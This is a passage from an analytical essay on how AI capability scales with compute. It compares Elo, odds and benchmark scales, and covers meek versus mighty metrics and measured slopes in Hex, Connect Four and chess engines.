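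Revenue also measures what customers pay, which may differ from what they gain. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn’t address the biggest question*, reported that OpenAI's own research showed no correlation between AI use and revenue per employee. This finding does not rule out large benefits later, because early customers may still be learning to use the tools, but it is a reason not to treat AI companies' sales as a measure of the value they create.

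### A guess about rank among professionals

Another way to measure a gain in skill is to count the people it overtakes. For AI systems that already match top human professionals, Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* proposes that a tenfold increase in effective compute could bring three times as many copies, each running 1.25 times as fast, and a 20-fold improvement in rank. A system that was the 1,000th best software engineer would become the 50th best. The post extends the ranking beyond first place by considering the best person from several Earths, then from many more.

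A 20-fold improvement for ten times the effective compute corresponds to an exponent of 1.3, so rank improves more than proportionally with compute. Unlike the revenue ratio, this figure is a guess. The post includes a warning that it is more speculative than usual, and its preferred estimate is a different one, about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, "with huge error bars".

That estimate draws on some measurements. GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 on several exams with known human results, although the gap ranged from 0.5 on the SAT to 1.9 on AP Calculus. Redwood estimated that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5. Three successive OpenAI reasoning models also improved by about one standard deviation each on programming contests and on a maths competition. However, the compute difference between the first two is again a guess.

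The two versions imply that people rise through the ranks at different speeds near the top of a field. In a profession of two million people, someone two standard deviations above the median ranks about 50,000th. One more standard deviation brings them to about 2,700th, and another to 63rd. Each additional standard deviation therefore moves them past a larger proportion of the people still ahead, whereas in the first version that proportion stays constant with each equal step.

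Neither version measures how much a higher rank is worth. Redwood thinks the best AI researchers achieve far more than typical ones, so returns in that job probably do not flatten immediately. Returns may flatten sharply in other fields, and even in AI research they could flatten sharply just beyond the human range, where nobody has data.

### What happens when the spending slows

The main reply to the argument from odds is that compute grows faster than the odds do. In the five-year example, compute rises 3,125-fold and the odds only 108-fold. The company uses about 2 units of compute for each unit of odds after one year, and 29 after five. A sceptic can therefore accept odds as the measure and still say that returns diminish, unless the curve is steeper than about 120 points per doubling.

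The odds grow exponentially only because compute does. If the company stops adding compute after year five, its odds stay at 108 to 1. If it keeps adding 2,500 units a year, as it did in year five, the odds rise by 41% in year six, 24% in year seven and 17% in year eight, compared with about 155% a year through year five.

Falling compute prices offset part of the cost of this growth. Altman describes Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months. If the price of compute halves that often, five years of fivefold annual growth still requires about 310 times the spending. On a flat budget, the falling price alone would multiply the odds by about 1.3 a year, so reaching 100 to 1 would take 17 years.

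Better algorithms could fill much of the gap. Altman cites the price per token (a word or part of a word), which fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. But that is the price of using models OpenAI had already trained, so it doesn't show that a stronger model will be cheaper to train. Ord cites a more relevant estimate, that efficiency triples each year. Together with Moore's law, that would multiply the odds by about 2.5 a year on a flat budget, nearly the same as in the table. But AI companies were rapidly increasing their research spending while algorithms improved at that rate, so the rate may not hold once their budgets stop growing.

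## The case that the curve decides nothing until the goal is named

Sami Liedes objected to Felten that chess gives us only an ordering of players. This objection leads to a third position, that the shape of the curve proves nothing by itself and any argument about diminishing returns has to start from what the user of the skill values.

Liedes overstated the problem, because game records show how often one player beats another as well as how the players rank. They distinguish a 91% score from a 60% score, but they don't show how much the higher score is worth.

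The choice of scale also affects how quickly AI systems in general appear to improve. Epoch AI treats its Capabilities Index as linear, but warns that other things people care about may not rise linearly with it. When Epoch launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. A steady rise on the index therefore corresponds to an accelerating rise in time horizon.

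### Contests and tasks without an opponent

Gregory Lewis (2026) develops this position in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. The claim that AI progress is slowing down requires a vertical axis on which each unit means the same amount of "better", just as each degree Celsius means the same amount of "hotter". Lewis argues that nobody has such an axis for AI capability.

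Using a test score to answer a question of this kind depends on two links, one between the score and the skill it measures, and another between that skill and whatever people care about. Even imprecise links preserve order, so someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4. To learn how much better, we would need both links to be very precise.

In games such as chess, being good is almost the same thing as winning, which is why Lewis accepts Bradley-Terry strength as a true ratio scale for contests. The same arithmetic works on any test if we treat the questions as opponents. A student who answers 6 out of 10 questions correctly has odds of 3 to 2, and one who answers 4 correctly has odds of 2 to 3, so the first is 2.25 times as strong. But that ratio compares their odds of answering such questions correctly, and doesn't mean that the first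 student is 2.25 times better at maths.

Most of the world's tasks, including most programming, are not contests. Lewis imagines one AI model outscoring another 99.9% of the time on a coding benchmark, which gives odds of about 1,000 to 1. Those odds don't imply that the first model is 1,000 times better at coding.

He uses two job applicants, Alice and Bob, to show how much the odds of being chosen can differ from the gap in ability. If Alice is 10% more productive, an employer who can reliably spot differences of 1% will nearly always hire her, while one who can reliably spot only differences of 50% will choose her much less consistently. The odds that she is hired over Bob change with the employer's judgement, even when the productivity gap stays the same.

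Compute curves have the same weakness. If a noisier way of deciding games halved the slope from 70 to 35 Elo points per doubling, a program would need about 2,760 times its opponent's compute for 10 to 1 odds, up from 52 times, even if the programs themselves were exactly as good as before.

The value of a given success rate also varies between tasks. Lewis suggests that an autopilot may be useless until it almost never makes a mistake, so nearly all its value would come from the last fraction of a percent. An AI system that makes scientific breakthroughs might be transformative at any success rate above zero, and a higher rate would then add little. Even if the two systems had identical curves of success against compute, extra compute could add the most value near the top of the curve for the autopilot and near the bottom for the research system.

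Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, applied a similar argument to benchmark design. A benchmark may happen to include many tasks of similar difficulty, which stretches that part of the scale, so ten points gained early may represent more or less progress than ten gained later. Lizka counts Elo among the "toy" metrics, whose units are clear because they come from the activity itself, but which directly measure little of what people want from AI. An AI agent's profits, or the time people save by using it, are closer to what people want.

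Combining many benchmarks does not remove the problem. Epoch's index uses the same S-shaped logistic curve as Elo's formula to relate a model's score on a benchmark to the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. In Lewis's illustration, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability and from 50% to 88% as two, because of the curve's shape. A straight line cut off at 0 and 100% fits the benchmark data about as well, with an R² of 0.87 against 0.86 for the logistic curve.

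Lewis expects such a substitution to change only fine details. He worries more about the assumption that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape. Benchmark designers also choose tasks that separate the latest models, and since 2024 many of those tasks have tested reasoning, which newer models are particularly good at. Part of the index's apparent acceleration in 2024 could come from this change in the tests, though Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive.

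He has doubts about odds even within chess. The best engines would never lose to a person, yet people hesitate to call them infinitely better. Humans lose because they eventually make a clear mistake and the engine does not. Avoiding mistakes may be only part of being good at chess. Top engines would also draw endlessly with each other from the normal starting position, so tournament organisers start games from unbalanced positions. The odds between two engines depend partly on which positions the organisers pick.

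### Two measures of one gap in chess

An exchange on the forum LessWrong shows how much the choice of scale can matter even when everyone accepts the ratings. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, the post that began it, claimed that the gap in chess ability between former world champion Magnus Carlsen and the median human is 10 to 1,000 times the gap between the median human and a "dumb human". The poster and a critic then both used ratings of roughly 2,850 for Carlsen, 1,000 for the median player and zero for the weakest.

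Carlsen leads the median player by 1,850 Elo points, or odds of about 42,000 to 1. The median player leads the weakest by 1,000 points, or about 316 to 1. The post's author divided the odds and found that the first gap was 133 times the second. The critic preferred to compare the Elo points directly, which makes the first gap 1.85 times the second.

The critic's main argument was that gaps should add up when placed end to end. Someone as far above the median as the median is above the weakest player would be rated 2,000. Another step of the same size leads to 3,000, which is above Carlsen's rating. So the gap from the median to Carlsen, supposedly 133 times as large as the gap from the weakest player to the median, is less than twice as large in rating points.

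The critic also imagined a player who gains 50 points by solving puzzles and another 50 by studying openings. Measured in points, the combined improvement is twice as large as either one alone. But each gain multiplies the player's odds by 1.33 and both together multiply them by 1.78, so the combined multiplier is only 1.33 times as large as a single one.

This is a good reason to use Elo for drawing gaps on a diagram, but it doesn't show that equal gaps have equal value. Suppose a promoter must pay a penalty whenever the favourite loses a game. The median player would lose about one game in 317 to the weakest, and Carlsen about one in 42,000 to the median, so the promoter's expected penalty per game is about 133 times higher for the first pairing. A favourite paid a fixed sum per win would earn almost the same in either pairing, since the expected scores are 99.7% and 99.998%. The post eventually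 comes to the question of which measure of chess ability is truly linear, which no set of game results can answer.

### Meek and mighty metrics

Fogelson and colleagues express this dependence on the measure mathematically by asking whether spending more produces a lasting advantage in performance. In 2025, three of them argued that models trained on a fixed budget would eventually catch up with the most expensive ones on common measures. In the new paper, the group works out which measures this is true for.

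Two developers start with the same effective compute, C₀. One keeps its spending constant, but better hardware and algorithms still multiply its effective compute by a factor a each year. The other benefits from the same progress and also raises its spending exponentially, so its effective compute is multiplied by a larger factor, b, each year. After t years they have aᵗC₀ and bᵗC₀.

A performance metric P, in the paper's sense, is a smooth function of compute that never falls as compute rises. Fogelson and colleagues call it "meek" if

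P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) → 0 as t → ∞

for every b > a > 1 and every starting amount C₀. The name recalls the biblical promise that the meek will inherit the earth, because on such a metric the fixed-budget model catches up in the long run. Every other metric of this kind is "mighty". On a mighty metric some gap remains, though it need not keep widening.

The paper's simplest theorem is that every metric with an upper bound, such as any benchmark scored from 0 to 100%, is meek. Each developer's performance never falls and cannot pass the bound. As both gain ever more compute, they approach the same highest attainable value, so the difference between them shrinks to zero.

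For metrics without a bound, the dividing line is log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Such a metric is meek if and only if P(C)/log log C tends to zero, which means that it grows more slowly than log log C. (The theorem also assumes that the metric's rate of growth relative to log log C eventually only rises or only falls.)

Taking the logarithms one at a time shows why. The logarithms of the two developers' compute are t log a + log C₀ and t log b + log C₀. These are straight lines with different slopes, so the difference between them keeps growing, but their ratio approaches log b/log a. Taking the logarithm again turns the ratio into a difference, so the gap in a metric equal to log log C approaches the constant log(log b/log a) instead of closing or growing indefinitely.

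Fogelson and colleagues estimate annual growth factors of 1.36 for hardware efficiency, 2.8 for algorithms and data, and 3 for the leading developers' spending. The product of the first two gives *a* ≈ 3.8, and the product of all three gives *b* ≈ 11.4. With these values, the gap in log log *C* settles at 0.6.

Log log C rises by a fixed amount each time compute is squared, while a log-linear curve rises by a fixed amount each time compute doubles and so grows much faster. Elo is therefore mighty as long as it stays linear in log compute, and so is Bradley-Terry strength, which grows even faster. Felten and his critics disagreed about which of these scales is natural, but the choice doesn't affect whether a lead in compute lasts.

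The same classification holds if compute grows as a power of time, because replacing t with log t turns exponential growth into power-law growth. If compute grew much more slowly than a power of time, some unbounded metrics could behave differently.

### A phone against a champion

Fogelson and colleagues use chess to illustrate both types of metric. Engines may keep gaining strength over many further orders of magnitude of compute, and stronger engines will keep beating weaker ones. But while people were once surprised that a computer could beat Kasparov, any cheap smartphone can now defeat a world champion, so a person who only wants to beat humans gains nothing noticeable from a better engine.

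The table combines their growth rates with a curve of 70 Elo points per doubling of effective compute. In it, a fixed-budget program and a program with rising spending both start level with a human champion who does not improve.

| Year | Elo gap between the programs | Fixed-budget program against the champion | High-spending program against the champion | High-spending program against the fixed-budget one |
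|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 111 | 69% | 80% | 65% |
| 2 | 222 | 83% | 94% | 78% |
| 5 | 555 | 98.0% | 99.9% | 96% |
| 10 | 1,109 | 99.96% | over 99.99% | 99.8% |

By year ten, the two programs' expected scores against the champion differ by about 0.04 percentage points, but the high-spending program now wins almost every game between them. The last three columns all use expected score, which cannot exceed 100%, so we need to know who the opponent is as well as whether the measure is bounded. The theorem treats a metric as a function of one developer's compute, so it applies to performance against a fixed opponent.

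The result also depends on the curve continuing to rise. When a program can play perfectly, as MoHex does on small Hex boards, its strength has a maximum, so strength becomes a meek metric too. Fogelson and colleagues similarly classify Elo as meek with respect to inference compute because Jones found that it eventually levels off.

Accuracy in image recognition can also be described in two ways, although Felten thought the field avoided the problem because its error rate is a natural measure. The accuracy percentage is meek because it cannot exceed 100%, while the number of nines in it (99%, 99.9% and so on) is mighty because it has no limit. Under a widely used scaling law for language models, halving a small error rate takes about 90 times the training compute, so each extra nine would take about three million times as much.

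Which description to use depends on the job. In another of the paper's examples, one software engineer checks an AI agent's code at regular intervals and wants fewer errors in each batch, while another wants the agent to work as long as possible before it needs checking. The first will see less and less difference between cheap and expensive models, because success on a batch cannot exceed 100%, but the second will keep benefiting from the expensive ones.

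The choice of goal can also reverse a policy recommendation. Some dangerous uses of AI do most of their harm once a model passes a threshold, such as being able to guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. In those cases, export controls on chips would only delay a restricted country, since its developers would cross the threshold later with better hardware and algorithms. If the harm depends instead on how many targets an attacker can hit or how quickly, a lead in compute may keep mattering, and controls could have a lasting effect.

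### What naming the goal settles

Whether chess programs improved linearly or exponentially depends on the choice of scale. The rest of the dispute is about utility, or how much each gain in skill is worth to the person who uses it. In a comment on his essay, Lewis asks for the "transfer function" that converts a measurement into whatever someone is interested in.

That question has better and worse answers. Lewis thinks people can roughly rank the sizes of gaps even without a proper unit. For example, they can judge that the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is larger than the gap between Iceland and the United States. He therefore rejects scales obviously chosen to give absurd results. He also points out that on an exponentially growing scale, the latest doubling adds as much as everything before it. If chess ability were proportional to Bradley-Terry strength,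 the last 2.4 years of Felten's record would count for as much progress as all the earlier decades combined.

The claim that the curve decides nothing is still too strong. Changing the vertical axis does not change how much compute a given result takes. A 91% score requires the same multiple of the opponent's compute whether we label the lead as 400 Elo points or as odds of 10 to 1. A buyer who knows what that score is worth can compare its value with the cost of the compute.

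The division into meek and mighty metrics doesn't account for how much compute an edge takes. Log-linear curves that gain 14 and 150 Elo points per doubling of compute both count as mighty, although the same edge takes vastly more compute on the first. The theorems establish whether a gap eventually closes, but someone deciding what to spend also needs to know how large the gap is and what it costs.

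Fogelson and colleagues also note that their framework does not cover rewards that depend on rank, such as a government contract that goes to whichever model performs best. Rank depends on several developers' compute at once, and a tiny increase can move one ahead of another. Even on a meek metric, the leading developer may always be very slightly better and win every contract in full. If luck affects the outcome, the expected reward depends on the odds between the rivals, so Elo becomes relevant again.

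The theorems also describe only the long run. On a meek metric the gap usually grows before it shrinks, and it can remain large for years. In the table, the two programs' scores against the champion are still about 12 percentage points apart after two years. Leading developers might also keep their best algorithms and data secret, which would slow everyone else and delay convergence. Convergence would still happen if some progress continued to spread.

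Finally, the framework assumes that the leading developers can keep increasing their spending faster than everyone else. They can do so only while revenue grows fast enough to pay for it, so Fogelson and colleagues call revenue a "singularly important metric" of AI capabilities. Lewis also considers economic measures the least bad, because what customers will pay for an upgrade shows how much they value it, even if it doesn't show how much more capable the model is. If revenue stopped keeping pace, the gap in compute could shrink, and a mighty metric would no longer guarantee a lasting lead.

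## How steep the measured curves are and where they flatten

The compute needed for an edge depends on the slope of the curve, and experimenters have measured slopes from 14 to 335 Elo points per doubling of compute. Part of this spread comes from differences between games, but the slope for a single chess program varies across the whole range, depending on how much compute it already has.

### Hex, from random to perfect play

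Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero programs on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The smallest networks had a single neuron, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. He saved copies of each program as it trained, about 2,800 in all, and rated them from matches of 1,024 games per pair.

For each amount of training compute, Jones kept the highest rating that any program had reached. The resulting curve is flat while the programs play no better than at random, then rises in a straight line until it flattens again at perfect play. The straight part gains 500 Elo points per tenfold increase in training compute, or about 150 per doubling, which gives a compute exponent of 1.25.

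The length of the straight part depends on the board. On the 9×9 board, random and perfect play are about 2,000 points apart, so getting from one to the other takes about four tenfold increases in compute. On the 3×3 board, Jones's fitted curve puts them only 240 points apart, and tripling the compute is enough. Each extra row and column multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Jones fitted one slope to all the boards, so his figure of 500 points per tenfold increase is an average over small and large boards.

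Jones writes that a program with twice its opponent's compute wins two thirds of the time, but his measured slope of 150 Elo points per doubling gives an expected score of 70% under the standard formula. Two thirds would require 120 points per doubling, or 400 per tenfold increase, which Neumann and Gros note corresponds to an exponent of 1. A different rating convention is unlikely to explain the gap, because Jones elsewhere overstates the effect of a rating difference. He writes that a player 2,000 points behind wins one game in a million, where the standard formula gives one in 100,000. Both remarks are probably loose rounding, but the choice of slope changes how much compute an edge requires. Winning at 10 to 1 odds takes 6.3 times the opponent's compute at the measured slope and 10 times at the rounded one.

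Jones also worried that ratings might be misleading if some programs beat each other in cycles (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A). To check, he rated every program only by its games against one top opponent. The curve had the same shape but was noisier and steeper, at 600 points per tenfold increase in compute, which raises the exponent to 1.5.

Jones's measured curve is therefore somewhat steeper than the curve from the toy model of random draws, which has an exponent of exactly 1. He hoped others would test whether the two-thirds rule held in other games, but it did not hold in the next games researchers measured.

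These programs all searched 64 positions for each move. When Jones varied the search from 1 to 512 positions, each program's rating followed an S-curve, rising quickly and then levelling off. Ten times the training was worth about 15 times the search, so 15 times the search should also add about 500 points. That is about 128 points per doubling of inference compute, or an exponent just above 1. Jones was surprised that search could replace training so easily. He suggested that a search only has to solve the position on the board, while training has to prepare the program for every position that might come up.

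### Connect Four, Pentago and two video games

Neumann and Gros used the same AlphaZero method on Connect Four, where players drop tokens into a grid to line up four, and Pentago, where they line up five on a board with rotating quarters. They repeated each training run six times and rated 1,326 Connect Four programs and 714 Pentago programs. They found an exponent of 0.55 for both games, which means about 66 Elo points per doubling of training compute. A program with twice its opponent's compute would score 59%, and it would need about 66 times its opponent's compute to have 10 to 1 odds of winning, roughly ten times the multiple in Hex.

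As in Hex, the line stayed straight until the programs neared perfect play. Neumann and Gros confirmed this for Connect Four by playing their programs against a perfect solver. For Pentago, they built a near-perfect opponent by giving their best program ten times the usual search and a database of optimal early moves.

They could not explain why the curve for Hex is so much steeper. The cause might be the game or the networks, since Jones made his networks deeper as well as wider, while they changed only the width. They also deliberately left most training settings untuned, and they warn that tuning could change the exponents, as it did for the first scaling laws of language models. The evidence is therefore stronger for a power law than for the exponent of 0.55.

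Strength rose more steeply with network size. When Neumann and Gros trained every network long enough that compute was no longer the constraint, strength grew as the number of parameters to the power of 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago. But larger networks take more compute to train, so the best size for a given amount of compute grows only as compute to the power of about 0.62. If the same rule held for chess and Go, DeepMind's original AlphaZero networks would have been up to a hundred times too small for the compute used to train them.

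*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, a 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, extends these measurements to games without an opponent. The team trained programs on Starpilot, a shooting game, and Craftax, a game of exploration and combat. To get Elo ratings, they had every program play the same 1,024 test levels. For each pair of programs, the higher score on a level counted as a win, and equal scores counted as a draw.

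In Starpilot, ratings rose by 241 points for each tenfold increase in training compute between 10^15 and 10^17 floating-point operations. In Craftax, they rose by 224 points over the same range. The corresponding exponents are 0.60 and 0.56, close to those for Connect Four and Pentago. Neumann and Gros also derived an exponent of about 0.5 from another team's work on simulated football, but for training data instead of compute.

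Zheng and colleagues tested their fitted lines on larger runs, which neither of the earlier studies had done. With ten times more compute than the largest run in the fit, the best Starpilot programs fell 41 points short of the prediction and the best Craftax programs exceeded it by 45. With a hundred times more, both fell about 80 points short. Zheng and colleagues present this as a success for prediction, and an 80-point error is small next to ratings of 1,300 and 2,200. But in Craftax, the last tenfold increase added only about 120 points for programs of the recommended size, instead of 224. This single smaller gain could come from noise or a poor choice of settings, or the curve could be starting to flatten.

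In these two games, a program that outscores another by one point on every level gets the same win rate as one that scores twice as much as its opponent, so the ratings don't reflect the margin of victory. This is Lewis's objection about Alice and Bob in another form. Zheng and colleagues concede that their Elo ratings give little information about how well a program does the task itself. Average game score, which might seem the more natural measure, did not follow a straight line in Craftax.

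Some curves turn down well before perfect play. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) found that in Checkers and the African board game Oware, strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Neumann and Gros ruled out perfect play as the cause because Oware programs trained with other settings reached higher ratings. In these games, a small set of endings appears often in the training data. The largest networks learned those late positions better than smaller networks did, but learned the more important early positions less well.

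### Chess programs and search

Chess enthusiasts have measured how much a finished program gains from searching more positions. In July 2021, the forum user hippke published *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a test of the program Stockfish 8. Stockfish played a copy of itself that had half the compute, then that copy played another with half of its own compute, and so on for twelve halvings.

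At the bottom of this ladder, going from about 4,300 to 8,500 positions per move added 335 Elo points. At the top, going from 8.7 million to 17.5 million added 14. The steps in between are uneven (one doubling added 108 points and the next only 35), but the gain per doubling clearly shrinks. The 14-point figure is uncertain because it comes from only 100 games. If four games in five ended in a draw, the standard error would be about 15 points. The Stockfish project says that accurate comparisons at this level typically take tens of thousands of games.

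Kai Laskos's *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)* had reported a smoother decline in an earlier program, Houdini 3. The first doubling, from 2,000 to 4,000 positions per move, added 303 points, and the thirteenth, to about 16 million, added 68. Gains from doubling also shrank in two other tests. Andreas Strangmüller's 2016 test of Komodo 9.3, recorded in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Match Statistics*, began with games of 10 seconds per player and ended with games of about 43 minutes. Adam Hair tested Gaviota with small searches, and his figures appear in *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, a forum thread by Muller, Laskos and JayRod.

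The table converts all of these results into compute exponents. Where the slope changes, it gives the first and last doubling.

| Game | Kind of compute | Range measured | Elo points per doubling | Compute exponent (α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | Training | Random to perfect play | 151 | 1.25 |
| Hex, rated against one opponent | Training | Random to perfect play | 181 | 1.50 |
| Hex, 9×9 board | Inference | 1 to 512 positions per move | about 128 | about 1.1 |
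| Connect Four | Training | Up to perfect play | 66 | 0.55 |
| Pentago | Training | Up to near-perfect play | 66 | 0.55 |
| Starpilot | Training | 10^15 to 10^17 operations | 73 | 0.60 |
| Craftax | Training | 10^15 to 10^17 operations | 67 | 0.56 |
| Chess, Stockfish 8 | Inference | 4,300 to 17.5 million positions per move | 335, falling to 14 | 2.8, falling to 0.12 |
| Chess, Houdini 3 | Inference | 2,000 to 16 million positions per move | 303, falling to 68 | 2.5, falling to 0.56 |
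| Chess, Komodo 9.3 | Inference | 10 seconds to 43 minutes per player | 144, falling to 51 | 1.2, falling to 0.42 |
| Chess, Gaviota | Inference | 2,000 to 256,000 positions per move | 194, falling to 124 | 1.6, falling to 1.0 |

hippke's rule of thumb for chess is about 300 points per doubling at very low compute and about 30 after ten doublings, with 70 in the region where programs usually run. The familiar figure of 70 is therefore one stretch of a bending curve. Where the stretch lies depends on the program. Houdini's gains fell below 70 points above about 4 million positions per move, by hippke's reading, and Stockfish's above about 1 million. Most of these chess results come from programs playing copies of themselves, which can inflate the measured gains.

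In the table, the slopes for training compute are constant, while most of those for inference compute fall. This may reflect how the curves were drawn more than anything about chess. Each of Jones's individual training runs also levelled off, and his line is straight only because he kept the best of many programs at each level of compute. The chess tests give more and more search to one fixed program, which resembles continuing a single training run past the point where a larger network would have been a better use of the compute.

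Hippke's test of Rebel 6, a chess program from the mid-1990s, fits this explanation. Rebel gained about 274 points from 200 times the compute, or 36 per doubling. To match Rebel on modern hardware, Stockfish 13 needed to search only one eight-hundredth as many positions per move. The 274-point gain is a rough estimate because it combines ratings from two lists and Rebel won none of its 1,911 games against Stockfish. But it suggests that the historical trend in chess, 73 points per doubling in Thompson and colleagues' data, stayed log-linear partly because programmers kept replacing old programs with new ones.

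### How a falling slope raises the price

On Houdini's curve, unlike a straight one, the multiple needed for 10 to 1 odds grows with the opponent's compute.

| Opponent's positions per move | Elo gain from the next doubling | Compute needed for 10 to 1 odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 303 | 2.5 times |
| 64,000 | 156 | 7 times |
| 1 million | 93 | about 39 times |
| 16 million | about 65 | about 290 times |

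The last column adds up Laskos's measured gains until they reach 400 points. The last two rows extend past his data using a formula he fitted to it, so they are less certain. In the third row, a player who assumed every doubling would add 93 points would expect to need 20 times the opponent's compute, about half the amount actually required.

Houdini's gain per doubling falls below 120 points at around half a million positions per move, so its returns in odds increase up to that level and diminish beyond it. Both sides of the argument about diminishing returns could therefore cite Houdini.

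The compute ratio needed for a given edge also depends on whether a player is compared with a weaker copy of itself or a stronger one. At 17.5 million positions per move, Stockfish 8 has 10 to 1 odds against a copy with about 1/170 of its compute. To gain the same odds over its present self, it would need about 400 million times as much compute if each doubling added 14 points, or 10,000 times as much if each added 30. It would need even more if the slope kept falling.

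### Draws

The curves flatten partly because programs have fewer mistakes left to remove as they approach perfect play, and partly because of draws. A chess player who makes no serious mistake can usually draw against a stronger opponent, which pulls the expected score towards 50%. The table shows how wins, draws and losses changed as the programs got stronger. The last row is an invented example.

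| Match | Wins | Draws | Losses | Elo gain | Wins per loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houdini 3, first doubling | 77% | 16% | 7% | 303 | 11 |
| Houdini 3, thirteenth doubling | 26% | 67% | 7% | 68 | 3.9 |
| Komodo 9.3, first doubling | 45% | 49% | 6% | 144 | 7.7 |
| Komodo 9.3, eighth doubling | 19% | 77% | 4% | 51 | 4.3 |
| Example | 8% | 90% | 2% | 21 | 4.0 |

In the example, the stronger player's expected score is 8% plus half of 90%, or 53%, which corresponds to a lead of 21 points. The stronger player wins four of every five games that have a winner, so if the rating counted only those games, the lead would be 241 points.

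In the real matches, as the Elo gain shrank, most of the former wins of the program with more compute became draws, while its share of losses hardly changed. For Houdini, wins per loss fell from 11 to about 4 over the first ten doublings and then stayed near 4. Laskos thought this ratio might be constant for long games, though his fitted curve also allowed for a slow decline.

Gaviota is the clearest example. With draws counted as half a win, its gain per doubling fell from 194 to 124 points, and the exponent dropped from 1.6 to 1.0. When Hair left the draws out, the gain fell only from 265 to 245 points, and the exponent stayed slightly above 2. H. G. Muller suggested in the same thread that the decline might be an artefact of the high draw rate, which makes Elo a poor measure of the quality of play. He proposed starting games from positions on the brink of a win or a loss, where even slightly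 better play should change the result.

The decline is real, not just an artefact, for anyone who is paid by the point. A player who scores 53% collects 53% of the prize money, regardless of how the decisive games split. The figures that exclude draws matter to someone who gains nothing from a draw and can keep playing until one side wins.

Draws do not fully explain the bend either. Hex cannot end in a draw, which fits its straight line. But Connect Four and Pentago can, and their lines stayed straight until the programs were close to perfect play.

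### Felten's rating ceiling

Felten predicted in 2018 that chess ratings would soon stop growing. He argued in the Princeton CITP post that no rating can exceed that of a player who always makes the best move, whom he called God. In his example, Alice makes a mistake on 1% of her moves and a game lasts 50 moves. She averages one mistake every two games, so Felten assumed that half of her games contain none. In those games she scores half the points against God. Even if she loses all the others, she scores 25% overall, which puts her no more than about 200 points below God.

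The arithmetic is cautious, because if Alice's mistakes fell at random, about 60% of her games would have none. The 1% error rate is a weaker assumption, since it comes from games against ordinary opponents, and a perfect opponent might steer her into positions where she makes mistakes more often.

Felten cited research by Ken Regan that put the rating of perfect play at about 3600, only about 200 points above Stockfish, the best program on Felten's graph. He thought AlphaZero might already be at 3500. At the historical rate of growth, he expected ratings to level off within a few years. He noted that the limit also applies to ExpElo, so exponential growth in strength would end too.

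Ratings kept rising after Felten's post. *Useful data*, a page from the Stockfish project's wiki, reports a tournament between successive versions in which Stockfish 15, from 2022, came out 428 to 514 points above Stockfish 9, which appeared weeks after the post. That is more than 100 points a year, at least twice the historical rate. The largest jump, of 174 to 217 points, came with version 12, which introduced a neural network to evaluate positions. The games were very fast, with five seconds per player plus a twentieth of a second per move, so the programs had more mistakes left to remove than they would in slow games. But hippke also gives Stockfish 13 a rating of 3630 at 17.5 million positions per move, compared with 3302 for Stockfish 8 at the same number. The newer rating is slightly above Regan's estimate for perfect play, although ratings from different lists are not strictly comparable.

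Nobody has a reliable estimate of the maximum rating. Laskos extended his Houdini curve to infinite compute and got about 4800 for perfect play. In a later thread, *Doubling of time control*, he inferred from the Komodo data that further doublings would add nothing at 3700 to 3800 on the same scale, because every game between copies of the engine would end in a draw. The lower figure may be the limit of Komodo's design rather than of chess.

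The levelling off that Felten expected appears in slower games from balanced openings. With a minute per player plus 0.6 seconds per move, Stockfish 17 leads Stockfish 14, which is three years older, by only 72 points. The programs play each opening twice, swapping colours, and 62% of these pairs are tied. From openings that favour one side, only 15% of the pairs are tied, and the lead is 164 points.

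The developers also measure the gap between the two versions by how much extra thinking time the older one needs to play the newer one level, a measure that doesn't depend on the openings or on Elo. In games of ten seconds per player, the older version needs about six times as much time. In games of a minute, it needs about 16 times as much, even though the newer version's Elo lead from balanced openings falls from 108 points to 72. Near the ceiling, a shrinking lead in rating points can therefore take more and more compute to close.

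## What it costs to keep a lead over a rival who is also spending

The earlier tables express the compute needed for an edge as a multiple of the opponent's compute, and they mostly treat the opponent's compute as fixed. A company that sells AI models competes with others that keep buying compute, so its costs depend on theirs.

If a program gains 70 Elo points per doubling of compute (α = 0.58) and its opponent stays at 1 unit, the program needs 3.3 units for odds of 2 to 1, 11 for 4 to 1, 36 for 8 to 1 and 118 for 16 to 1. Each doubling of the odds, or each further 120 Elo points, multiplies the compute needed by 3.3. People usually have this case in mind when they say that the compute needed for an edge grows exponentially. It also applies when a company compares its new model with last year's, because the old model doesn't improve.

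Suppose the opponent's compute grows fivefold every year. To hold 2 to 1 odds, the program always needs 3.3 times the opponent's compute, so its own compute must also grow fivefold a year, from 3.3 units at the start to 16 after one year and about 10,000 after five. If both sides double their compute, the odds stay the same. To double its odds every year against this opponent, a leader must multiply its compute by about 16 a year, a factor of 5 to keep up and 3.3 to pull ahead.

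Using a constant multiple of the opponent's compute can still become unaffordable. The leader uses 2.3 more units than its opponent at the start and about 7,200 more after five years, so its income needs to grow as fast as the opponent's spending.

### The contest success function

Economists have a standard model of such races, which Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980 to study lobbying. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, describe two players who bid for a political favour of known value. Both pay their bids whether they win or lose, and a higher bid improves a player's chances without guaranteeing success. If the bids are x and y, then

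probability that the first player wins = x^R / (x^R + y^R)

The second player's probability has y^R as its numerator, so dividing the first player's probability by the second's gives odds of (x/y)^R. This has the same form as the compute curve, with money in place of compute and R in place of α. In the lottery analogy, a player who spends x holds x^R tickets.

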